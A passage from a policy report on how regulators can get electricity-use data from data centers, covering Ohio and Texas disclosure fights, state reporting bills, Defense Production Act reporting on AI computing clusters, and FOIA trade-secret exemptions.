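Consumer advocates want to know whether households are paying for equipment that data centers need. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, promises in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) to keep working to make data centers responsible for their energy and for grid upgrades. To check whether households are paying for a given site's equipment, an advocate needs the site's contracted capacity, its actual peak demand, and the cost of what the utility built for it. An advocate who signs a protective agreement may be able to see these figures, but cannot use them to explain publicly why a rate is too low.

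Business customers can have the same problem. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association announced an appeal against AEP Ohio's tariff in *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025), and WOWO reports that the group considers the 30,000 MW figure speculative. The later fall in requests supports its doubts. A list of the 90 sites, even without names, would have let the parties look for duplicate or unlikely projects before the PUCO relied on the total. The appeal was still pending on 24 March 2026, when the consumers' counsel filed its brief defending the tariff, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

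Operators object that a site's load reveals how much computing they are building and when it will be ready. Utilities worry that disclosure would weaken their position in negotiations and drive customers elsewhere. Ohio law makes information held by the PUCO public by default but protects trade secrets. The owner must show that the information has economic value because others do not know it, and that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A plan to add 200 MW next year fits that test well. The case is weaker for last year's electricity use at a site visible from the road, especially if the operator has already announced the site's capacity.

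In 2025, the Ohio Supreme Court let AEP Ohio restrict access to confidential documents in a case about one of the utility's earlier rate plans. One Power, an energy company that competes with AEP Ohio, wanted its chief executive to read the documents, but AEP Ohio would share some of them only if One Power kept them from employees involved in competing business. The PUCO refused to order wider access, and the court upheld that decision because One Power had not shown what specific harm the limit caused, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan*. A party in this position would do better to hire an outside expert, who can usually read such material, and to explain exactly which figure it needs and why.

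In November 2025, Virginia's commission ordered Dominion to file by 2 February 2026 its rules for the queue of large customers waiting for a connection. Dominion had set these rules itself. The commission wanted to examine them in a formal case, reasoning that a "transparent process" would serve the public interest. The order opened the rules to outsiders, but not necessarily the names and loads of the customers in the queue.

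A commission could give both sides much of what they want by requiring an annual report that lists each site's contracted capacity, highest metered demand and energy delivered. Staff and the consumer advocate would see the full report. The commission could replace names with codes in the public version and delay its release by a year or two so that the figures reveal less about an operator's plans. In a county with only one large data center, readers could easily identify the site despite the code, so the commission would have to decide whether to publish its figures.

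### Sites that a tariff case misses

Many commissions have little or no control over city-owned utilities and cooperatives. Ohio law excludes city-owned and nonprofit electric utilities from its definition of a public utility, so the PUCO could not make them file a data-center tariff like AEP Ohio's. The American Public Power Association reports that AMP, which supplies city-owned utilities, and Buckeye Power, which supplies cooperatives, filed a joint brief in the AEP Ohio case. The PUCO declined to consider their proposal because it concerned wholesale effects outside the commission's powers. Someone seeking data on a site served by a city-owned utility or cooperative would have to start with the city council or the cooperative's board.

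The gap is smaller when a data center buys its energy from a competitive supplier, because the local utility still delivers the power and normally reads the meter. A commission can get the quantity from the utility, but the price is in the supplier's contract, which the commission does not usually approve. Virginia's order makes most new GS-5 customers pay Dominion's minimum generation charge even if they buy from another supplier, so Dominion will keep a record of their contracted demand too.

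Generation on the customer's side of the meter is harder to track, because the utility may know the size of the generators but not how much they run. A data center with no grid connection may have no utility. West Virginia lets its economic development agency certify up to two "microgrids" for new data centers, separate from the system that serves regulated customers, according to Latham & Watkins. A commission could not get records for such a site from a utility, so the state would need a law that lets it demand information from the data center's operator or the power plant's owner.

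## State laws and orders that question data centers directly

In 2026 Texas questioned data-center developers directly instead of through their utilities. Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for new connections until ERCOT had audited the projects. Nearly all the developers answered, but only a handful agreed to make their answers public.

### What Abbott ordered

In a letter of 10 June, the Office of the Texas Governor (2026) asked ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas for a joint memorandum, due by 17 July, on what they had done under their existing authority and where statutes limited them. On 3 August, Governor Abbott (2026) ordered both bodies to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before approving any more, and to deny a connection to any project that did not comply. Requests to connect had reached about 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times ERCOT's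 record peak demand, and data centers accounted for roughly 90% of them.

Abbott asked for each project's projected annual and peak electricity use, and its progress in building or buying on-site generation. He also asked about water, cooling, public subsidies, effects on neighbors, and who owned or controlled the project. The ownership answers could link a campus to its parent company when the utility account is in a little-known subsidiary's name.

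The legal basis for refusing a connection is less clear. In his letter, Abbott mentioned the General Appropriations Act, the state budget law under which the commission had already surveyed data centers about their water and power use, and some had not complied. But he cited no provision that lets the state deny electricity to a company for not answering a survey, and a governor's letter cannot create one. In *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. City Public Service Board* (2001), the Texas Supreme Court held that the commission has only the powers the legislature expressly gives it and those reasonably necessary to use them.

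Senate Bill 6, which Abbott signed in June 2025, gives some of the questions a firmer legal basis. Compute Law Blog describes it as a major overhaul of the rules for connecting large customers. The law generally applies from 75 MW and requires applicants to disclose their backup generators and any similar request they have made elsewhere in Texas. A commission rule that ERCOT (2026) quoted in an unrelated notice also requires "market participants" to comply with its data requests on time. A developer still waiting for a connection could argue that it is not yet a market participant.

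### ERCOT's two questionnaires

ERCOT was already preparing to study a first group of large customers together, in a process called Batch Zero. After Abbott's letter, ERCOT (2026) held back its decisions on how to classify each project in the group. It then sent out two sets of questions, one to check whether Batch Zero projects were ready to build and the other to collect the information on energy, water and communities that Abbott had requested.

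| | Batch Zero verification | Community impact survey |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 231 requests, to customers seeking at least 75 MW | 247 projects seeking at least 75 MW and 214 seeking 25 to 75 MW |
| Subject | Land, permits and eligibility | Energy, water, subsidies, ownership and local effects |
| Deadline | 23 September, with extensions available | 12 October |
| Support for the answers | Sworn statement and supporting documents | Respondent's statement that the answers are accurate |
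| Stated result of not answering | Exclusion from Batch Zero | ERCOT reports the project to the commission and the governor |

KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives the number of verification requests. The forms on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page show that the local utility must also swear to its own answers, so ERCOT can compare a developer's account of a project with the utility's.

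### Why developers answered

In his letter, Abbott threatened developers with the loss of a grid connection but did not mention a fine. According to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), ERCOT planned to exclude from Batch Zero any project that ignored the verification questions or gave a materially false answer. Batch Zero results were due on 9 April 2027, and an excluded project would have to wait for a later study.

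The consequences of ignoring the community impact survey were vaguer. A commission spokesman said the state would deal with such projects "on a case-by-case basis", according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Still, Abbott had written about denying connections, and few developers would want to take that risk.

An older Texas survey suggests that a penalty alone achieves much less. The Texas Water Development Board has surveyed major water users, including data centers, every year since 2020, and the state's Water Code requires them to respond. Mondaq's *Texas Escalates Data Center Oversight With Attorney General Water-Use Investigation* explains that failing to return the form is a Class C misdemeanor, which in Texas carries a fine of up to $500, and makes a company ineligible for certain environmental permits. Yet FOX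 7 Austin's *156 Texas data centers warned to comply with water use reporting requirements* reports that in September 2026 the state's attorney general opened an investigation into hundreds of data-center developments that had not responded, and that his office sent letters to 156 of them.

The Water Development Board cannot prosecute, so it depends on county and district attorneys, who had shown little interest until then. ERCOT, by contrast, controls access to the grid, which developers badly want. That difference probably explains much of why the audit got a better response, but other pressures were also growing. On 21 September, three weeks before the survey was due, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-center projects until the audit was complete.

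Response rates by project size would help distinguish between these explanations. Projects of 25 to 75 MW were outside Batch Zero, so they could not lose a place in it. If their response rate was similar to that of larger projects, the general threat to deny connections, or the halt on permits, may have been enough to prompt responses.

Halting connections to collect data delayed developers that had done nothing wrong. It also delayed ERCOT's long-term demand forecast, which influences what power lines utilities build.

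### Answered, verified and published

The 95% response rate that KEDT reported on 3 December measures how many projects answered, not how complete or accurate their answers were. If it covers all 461 projects in the survey, about 438 responded and 23 did not. In September, ERCOT executive Chad Seely had told the commission that ERCOT could publish a "report card" on deficient responses.

For verification, a developer might prove its right to a site with a lease or deed, but that does not confirm its forecast of the site's electricity use. The survey's energy figures therefore rest mainly on the developer's own statement that they are accurate. Texas Public Radio notes that the verification process also leaves out water, noise and other community effects.

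Nobody can check most of those figures against a meter yet because the sites are not running. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT had observed only 5.9 GW of large customers drawing power, with another 3.2 GW approved but not yet operating. The pause on connections also excluded data centers under construction that already had approval, sites that generate all their own power, and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). The audit is a useful record of developers' plans but a poor source on electricity use at existing data centers.

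Publication depends on the developer's consent. ERCOT first promised to keep individual answers confidential and release only totals. According to Foxhall's *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (2026), ERCOT later sought to publish each project's water use, electricity demand and noise levels. By 3 December, six projects had agreed, less than 1.5% of those asked.

Developers had little reason to agree to the terms. They must release all their answers or none, because Seely ruled out what he called an "à la carte menu". Regulators will not name the projects that decline, so refusing has no consequences for a developer. The number agreeing may still rise before ERCOT publishes the answers in January 2027, since ERCOT had only just dropped its request to publish exact locations.

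As of early December 2026, ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present the results to the commission on 17 December. Its report may give totals for projected demand and on-site generation, but under the confidentiality promise it should not reveal an individual project's answers without permission.

### Proposals in other states

Several legislatures have considered making operators report every year, even if they seek nothing from the state. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists 17 measures in 15 states as of 15 March 2026, some of which also cover electricity. It is unclear whether any state had, by early December, enacted a general duty for operators to report their annual electricity use. Before relying on one of these measures, readers can check with the legislature whether it passed and in what form.

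The California and Colorado bills differ considerably in the sites they would cover and the detail they would require.

| | California AB 1577 | Colorado SB 26-102 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Owners of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing capacity | Operators of new sites with a peak above 30 MW, or existing sites that add that much, with a 60 MW test for several sites together |
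| Recipient | State Energy Commission | Department of Public Health and Environment |
| Frequency | Monthly | Yearly, from June 2028 |
| Electricity data | Total use, capacity, PUE and on-site generation | Annual consumption, among other items |
| Penalty for not reporting | None in the March text | None in the bill's summary |
| Public figures | Yearly, anonymized and combined | On the department's website |

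California's bill would reveal much more about how a site operates. Suppose a data center with 20 MW of installed computing capacity reports using 9,000 MWh in a 30-day month, with a PUE of 1.25. The state could calculate the average power that its computers used:

9,000 MWh ÷ 1.25 ÷ 720 hours = 10 MW

The equipment would be running at half its rated capacity. State staff could track that figure monthly, but the bill would keep it from the public by forbidding disclosure of an individual customer's energy consumption.

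Colorado's bill would stop utilities from supplying a large site that has not met certain financial and clean-energy conditions. The bill's summary does not include filing the annual report among those conditions, so the state might need another way to enforce the reporting requirement. A Pennsylvania bill would require every data center operating in the state to report yearly on energy and water.

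### Objections and replies

Ed Hirs, an energy fellow at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that developers would find the ERCOT survey "very, very intrusive". He accepted that energy and water use matter to regulators, but thought ERCOT did not need to ask about finances or ownership to decide which projects to connect. He warned that the survey could deter some companies from building in Texas.

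The argument about deterrence is hard to assess because some of the projects that drop out may be speculative and would never have been built, as probably happened in Ohio when developers had to start paying for studies. Hirs is more persuasive on relevance. ERCOT needs to know a site's peak demand to connect it safely, but not its local tax breaks. Abbott wanted that information for planned legislation, which is a reasonable purpose but a weaker ground for denying a connection.

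Two California bills try to answer complaints about special treatment and extra work. AB 2619 includes a finding that the state has long required individual businesses to report water withdrawals and discharges, and it proposes a similar approach for data centers. AB 1577 would let an owner submit a substantially similar report already prepared for another government. In Texas, Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman told the companies that publishing their answers would help show they were "a good neighbor" before the legislature meets.

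### Disclosure as a condition of connection

A state legislature can generally require companies operating in the state to report their electricity use. When a state agency cannot demand this data from data centers, it is usually because the legislature has not given it the power to do so. A state can also get the data without a general reporting law by making disclosure a condition of a grid connection or a tax break, but an agency still needs authority to impose that condition.

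A connection condition, like a tariff term, is easiest to defend when the information it requires bears on cost or reliability. A commission could defend requiring yearly reports of actual electricity use as a check on the forecasts it relied on to approve new lines, but questions about light controls or corporate finances would need clearer statutory support.

A developer that ERCOT excluded for refusing to answer would struggle to get a quick ruling. In *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity and that complaints against it must go to the commission first. The commission's chairman was one of the two people Abbott ordered to carry out the audit. Most developers would probably rather answer 250 questions than risk their place in the queue, so Texas may never have to defend the condition in court.

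A state has less leverage over a data center once the site is running. In an earlier survey about the technical behavior of large computing loads, ERCOT (2025) told customers without approval to draw power that answering was "a condition for energization". Customers already drawing power received a request for information with a deadline of 31 August 2025. A state that wants consumption data every year should therefore write the reporting duty into the connection agreement, along with a penalty that still applies once the site has power. The agreement should also specify which figures the state will publish, because asking for consent afterward worked badly in Texas.

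This approach does not cover sites that never connect to the grid, and strict conditions could make staying off the grid more attractive. Maria Faconti, an energy lawyer at K&L Gates, said some of her clients were already preparing in case Texas required data centers to bring their own generation.

### Disclosure as a condition of tax relief

Tax relief can give the state leverage over these self-powered sites too. Texas exempts equipment for qualifying data centers from its 6.25% state sales tax. For a company buying $1 billion of servers, the saving would be:

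$1,000,000,000 × 6.25% = $62.5 million

That is about 13 times the maximum civil penalty for ignoring a mandatory EIA survey for a year. Qualifying tenants can also claim the exemption, so a reporting condition could apply to an AI developer that buys its own chips and rents the building. A connection agreement would usually cover only whoever applied for service, such as the landlord.

A reporting condition on a tax exemption is easier to defend than one on a grid connection, because a company can turn down the exemption and still operate. The legislature would have to write the condition into law, and companies that already have an exemption might argue that the state cannot change its terms. The law would also need to let the tax office share the data with energy regulators, since tax offices usually have to keep company filings confidential. A company that values secrecy more than the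 tax saving could still avoid reporting by declining the exemption.

Abbott planned to work with the legislature on requiring data centers to report electricity and water use and on phasing out some of their tax incentives, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*. If lawmakers ended the incentives without passing the reporting requirement, Texas would lose the leverage they provide. The legislature convenes in January 2027, when Troutman Pepper Locke expects the commission to ask for broader authority over the industry. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who succeeds Abbott that month, has pledged a moratorium on data centers.

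## Using the Defense Production Act to demand reports on clusters and their power

The Defense Production Act lets the federal government question companies that want nothing from it, whereas Texas could question developers because they wanted a grid connection. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Presidents mostly use it to move government orders to the front of a supplier's queue and to subsidize industries that matter to defense, but Section 705 (50 U.S.C. § 4555) also lets them demand information. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act to require reports on large AI computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

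### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President obtain information from "any person" if he considers it necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act, or the regulations and orders issued under it. Unlike EIA's power under section 13, this power applies whether or not the person owns premises or is a major energy consumer. The President can therefore question an AI developer that rents all its computing as easily as the company it rents from. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

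The government can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". An inspector would probably need a warrant if the operator refused entry, as with an EIA inspection.

Before an inquiry begins, a competent official must define its scope and purpose. The government must also make sure that no federal or other responsible agency can already supply "adequate and authoritative data".

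Willfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law can raise a company's fine to $200,000, about as much as EIA's maximum civil penalty adds up to in 15 days. Prison might worry the executive who signs the refusal, but a court order would probably put more pressure on the company, as it would in an EIA survey. A judge can enforce a subpoena and punish continued refusal as contempt, and section 706 lets the government seek an injunction.

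Section 705's secrecy rule is looser than EIA's confidentiality pledge. Officials may not publish or disclose an answer if the company asks for confidential treatment or the President deems the answer confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. But section 705 doesn't limit the use of answers to statistical purposes, so the Commerce Department could compare a developer's report with a utility's meter readings and question the developer about a mismatch. EIA could not do this with answers protected by its pledge.

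It is less certain whether Commerce could share answers with another agency. Until 1992, a separate paragraph of section 705 barred disclosure of records from Korean War price controls "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with some exceptions. The mention of other agencies there suggests that the general ban on disclosure does not cover sharing within the government. Still, an official would want written legal advice before sharing answers, because an unlawful disclosure could lead to prison.

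### Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed Commerce to use its powers under the Defense Production Act to collect information on AI, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) explains. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Developers of the most powerful AI models had to report on their training, security and safety tests.

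The order set an interim threshold for clusters, to apply until Commerce wrote its own. A cluster met it if its machines were in one data center, were networked at more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. With the leading chips of 2023, a cluster that size needed very roughly 100 MW.

On 29 January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had compelled developers to submit reports and that they also had to report large clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that surveys defense suppliers, ran this first round as a pilot. It is unclear how many companies answered or how many clusters they declared. Few sites met the threshold at the time, so the number of clusters was probably small.

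The order did not require developers to report any electricity figures. A developer could satisfy the cluster requirement by reporting an address and a number of operations per second, without naming its utility or giving the site's peak demand. BIS could have added questions about electricity to its pilot, but it is unclear whether it did.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed to make the reports permanent and quarterly. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have added the reporting requirement to the bureau's regulations on industrial-base surveys. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the proposed thresholds as 10^26 operations for training a model and, for clusters, 10^20 operations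 per second with networking of at least 300 gigabits per second. Companies would also have had to report their plans for the next six months, so a cluster due to open in the spring would have appeared in a report at about the time the utility was preparing to connect it.

According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would also have had to answer follow-up questions from BIS. The proposed topics mostly concerned AI models, such as who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and how the model performed in safety tests. Only a general category for national security risks could have covered electricity.

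Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. This would have helped with checking declarations, because an investigator can test a signed statement that a company has no large cluster against a power bill. A company that simply files nothing may be hiding a cluster or may not know about the rule.

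The proposed rule never became binding. Commerce had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705, so a later administration could use that power again.

It is unclear whether any later federal measure had restored cluster reporting by early December 2026. Readers can check 15 CFR Part 702, where the 2024 rule would have gone, and OMB's list of surveys approved for BIS. Without such a measure, developers have no general federal duty to declare their clusters, and there would be no official declarations to compare with electricity records.

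### Is the power still in force?

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent sections, and section 705 is not one of them. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

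Since the second lapse, Congress has renewed the Act for a few months at a time. One extension ran to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated 2 August, would move the expiry date to 11 December. On 2 September, President Trump signed a stopgap funding law with the same end date, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department was still announcing new spending under the Act in mid-October, which suggests the extension became law.

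Section 705 was therefore very probably in force in early December 2026 and due to expire within days. An agency should confirm the expiry date in the signed law before sending a demand.

Congress seemed likely to pass another stopgap funding bill but had not agreed on one by 1 December. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the White House suggested funding the government through 31 March 2027, while some Democrats wanted a shorter extension into February. Extending government funding would not necessarily extend the Defense Production Act, since the August draft extended the Act in a separate clause.

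H.R. 7688 would renew the Act for longer, through September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

If the Act lapsed, the government could try to rely on section 705, which lets the President demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Read alone, that wording would preserve the power until December 2028. But section 705 is one of the provisions that expire, and a power cannot easily outlast the section that creates it. The government could reply that ending the power when the section expires would make the extra two years meaningless, a result courts try to avoid. This argument is too uncertain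 for an agency to plan a new survey around it.

The government has a stronger legal basis for enforcing demands that were due before a lapse, because section 706 preserves cases about earlier duties and offenses. If a company willfully ignored a lawful demand due on 10 December, prosecutors could still charge it in January.

### What a new survey would ask

A new survey could collect electricity data along with the three facts that the 2023 order required companies to report. It would need to go to the developer, the data-center operator and the utility.

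| Subject | Developer or cluster owner | Data-center operator | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Address, building and hall of each cluster | Names of tenants and the halls they lease | Service address, account name and meter numbers |
| Size | Number and model of chips, total computing power | IT design capacity of each hall | Contracted capacity |
| Electricity use | Any power readings it receives | Monthly energy delivered to each tenant's equipment, and PUE | Hourly readings, monthly energy and highest demand |
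| On-site generation | Whether it owns or leases a power plant | Monthly output used on site | Any generator it knows of behind the meter |
| Next six months | Chips due to arrive | New halls and generators | Approved increases in capacity |

Suppose a developer declares one cluster in a leased building, and the operator's submeters show that the cluster draws an average of 38 MW. With a PUE of 1.25, that accounts for 47.5 MW at the utility meter. If the utility's readings average 90 MW, the other 42.5 MW is going to something else in the building, which may be an ordinary cloud tenant or more of the developer's chips in a hall it leased through a subsidiary. Commerce could use the operator's list of tenants to determine whom to ask next.

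Utilities cannot apply a threshold in operations per second, because they don't know what chips their customers run. Commerce could instead collect meter numbers from developers and operators, then ask utilities about those meters. This would reveal clusters reported as smaller than they are, but not undeclared ones. To find those, Commerce would also have to ask utilities for a list of all computing sites above a power threshold, such as the 50 MW used for PJM's registry. It would need to lower that threshold over time as newer chips do more computing with the same power.

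### Can the government question a utility?

"Any person" clearly includes utilities, because the Act defines "person" to cover corporations, other organized groups, and state and local governments and their agencies. City-owned utilities and cooperatives would therefore have to answer, even where FERC and the state commission cannot make them report.

Section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act does not stop Congress from letting other agencies request information about retail electricity sales under a different law. A utility might object that retail sales belong to the states, but that division of authority limits what FERC can do under the Federal Power Act. Reporting a customer's meter readings also leaves the state's rates and service rules unchanged.

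Many utilities have promised data centers that they will keep their load data confidential. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, a permanent section, protects a company from damages for complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid. This protection might not extend to an informal request, so a utility would have good reason to insist on a formal order before handing over data.

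Under the secrecy rule, only "the person furnishing such information" can ask for confidential treatment, so a data center would have no right to request it for figures its utility supplied. Commerce could close this gap by deeming all site-level answers confidential before it sends the survey, which might also make a lawsuit less likely.

### Finding a purpose under the Act

Section 705 covers "any person," but the information requested must still serve the Act. If Commerce had a cluster-reporting rule in force under that section, it could ask utilities for meter readings to enforce it. Without such a rule, Commerce would need another purpose under the Act to request the readings.

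An industrial-base study is the most convincing option. Commerce could study how much AI computing the United States could make available for defense, where it is, and whether electricity supply limits its growth. Chip counts, capacity, power use and on-site generation help answer those questions. Commerce would have more trouble explaining why it needed to know which topics a developer trained its model on.

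The word "study" also implies a defined subject and an end. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the Pentagon and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on what is holding back additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, in the defense industry. The outlet lists the survey under the Defense Production Act, although its summary does not give the legal basis. A survey of clusters done once or every few years would be much like this one. A quarterly report with no end date would be harder to call a study, though Congress set no limit on how often the government may repeat a study.

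The Act's treatment of energy offers another purpose for demanding reports. The U.S. Code (2023) designates energy as a "strategic and critical material", and the Act's definition of national defense covers energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Roll Call reports that the president recently determined that grid infrastructure is "essential to the national defense". The Energy Department cited that determination when it offered up to $50 million for a transmission project that should add about 290 MW of capacity for Appalachian Power's customers in Virginia and West Virginia.

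The department could reasonably ask Appalachian Power which large customers need that capacity and how much they draw, because the answers would help show whether the money is well spent. The Energy Secretary could also ask on his own authority, since a 1974 executive order delegated to him the President's functions under the Act relating to the "use" of energy, among other things.

The energy designation expressly gives the President no new power to allocate electricity or set its price. The government can still use it as a good basis for questioning utilities, but it is a poor basis for questioning developers because it doesn't by itself show why the government needs a particular developer's chip count. A survey of all three groups should therefore rest on an industrial-base study of computing and the electricity it needs.

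A court would probably apply the *Morton Salt* test here too, and section 705 helps the government because it gives the President discretion over what information to collect. A judge could still ask whether the stated study was genuine. If officials had publicly described the survey as a way to police AI companies, the companies would cite those statements as evidence that the study was a pretext.

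### OMB approval and existing data

Commerce would need OMB's approval to send the survey to ten or more companies, because the Paperwork Reduction Act has no exception for the Defense Production Act. OMB.report's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* is a copy of section 705 included with an earlier clearance request. That request has the same number prefix as BIS's 2024 rule, so BIS appears to seek OMB's approval for such surveys routinely.

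The rule against asking for data that another agency already has could cause more difficulty. Once EIA has collected the first responses to Form EIA-872, a data center could argue that the government already has its annual electricity use figure. Commerce could reply that the figure is not "available" because EIA's confidentiality pledge prevents EIA from sharing it. The utility totals required by section 2114 would not be adequate if they combined many sites.

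State commissions pose a harder problem because a commission is arguably an "other responsible agency" and may have a site's contracted capacity in a sealed exhibit. Before sending the survey, Commerce should ask the commissions in the main data-center states what data they hold and whether they can share it. It should keep a record of their answers so that it can show a judge it checked.

The Act requires regulations to ensure that officials follow these steps. Commerce has such regulations for its surveys, in Part 702. If the Energy Department ran the survey, it would first need to confirm that it had suitable regulations of its own or issue some, which could add months.

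### Can a wartime law support permanent AI reporting?

Critics of the 2023 order could argue that Congress gave the President these powers to prepare industry for war, and that he cannot use them to supervise a technology indefinitely. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly that the Act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" because administrations keep expanding what counts as national defense. On that view, a President who can require quarterly reports on AI clusters could require them from any industry he considers important.

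Commerce's description of the 2024 rule helps the critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like regulating a product than measuring what an industry can supply. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. A company challenging permanent AI reporting would almost certainly cite that case.

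Defenders can answer that Congress itself did much to expand the Act's scope. The original Act defined national defense as the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. As Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts, Congress later adopted a broader view as it came to worry about supply chains, critical infrastructure and the decline of domestic industry. Congress also expressly authorized industry studies, without requiring a war or shortage. A duty to report is also much lighter than the Act's other powers, since it doesn't require a developer to sell anything, accept a government order or get permission to train a model. Grabow's essay is mainly about subsidies, which a survey doesn't provide.

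The objection is strongest against open-ended demands for safety-test results, which go furthest beyond measuring industrial capacity. It is much weaker against a survey of chips and megawatts that has a stated end. Section 705 would probably authorize that survey, along with follow-up questions about answers that don't match the electricity records. The government would need a power other than section 705 to stop a developer from training a model because its cluster is larger than declared.

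The Act is also an unreliable basis for collecting data every year. Congress could let it lapse again, and a President can immediately end a reporting duty created by executive order. Tracking how clusters grow would require several years of comparable figures, and the 2023 order did not last long enough to produce them.

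## Trade secrets and public-records requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and every state has its own law for state and local bodies. Requesters generally don't have to give a reason, so a rival cloud company gets the same answer as a journalist or a neighbor. Virginia gives the right to request records only to its own citizens and to news media that serve the state. Public-records laws do not usually cover the files of a privately owned utility or a data center, so a requester has to find a public body that already holds the electricity data.

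### What counts as confidential

A federal agency must release a record unless one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and, more broadly, confidential "commercial or financial information" that comes from outside the government.

A site's annual electricity use is probably not a trade secret under this exemption. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, limits the term to a secret, valuable plan, formula, process or device directly related to production. Courts have refused trade-secret status to an airbag's performance characteristics and to the size of an ore reserve, and a total in megawatt-hours is more like those than like a formula. An operator would have a stronger argument under the exemption's broader category.

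Until 2019, courts generally treated information that a company had to submit to the government as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A newspaper had requested the yearly amount of food-stamp benefits redeemed at each store in the country, and a trial judge had ordered the data released because the predicted harm was speculative. The Supreme Court held that "confidential" means private or secret, and that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. A store's yearly redemptions are closely analogous to a data center's yearly electricity use.

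The Court left open whether the government must give an assurance of confidentiality. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* still advises agencies to consider whether they gave one. An agency can give an assurance expressly, for example in a regulation, or imply one through a long history of protecting similar records. It can also rule one out by announcing in advance that it will publish the answers. EIA reserved the right to release most answers to its 2024 cryptocurrency form, so miners would have had a weak claim that a site's electricity consumption was confidential.

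An operator also needs evidence that it keeps the figure private. According to the Department of Justice's guide, courts consider whether a company restricts access internally, marks its documents and requires confidentiality agreements. In *Public Citizen v. USDA* (2022), a judge found that an agency's impressions of industry practice were not enough. If an agency calculates a load factor from an operator's answers, the result can still count as information from the operator, so the exemption may still apply.

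Harm may still matter because a 2016 amendment to FOIA allows an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the relevant harm under Exemption 4 is to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. A requester could therefore ask the agency how disclosing a facility's annual electricity use from two years ago would harm those interests.

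### When another law forbids release

FOIA Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion to release the information or specifies what the agency may withhold. The agency does not have to show that the company kept the information private or that release would cause harm.

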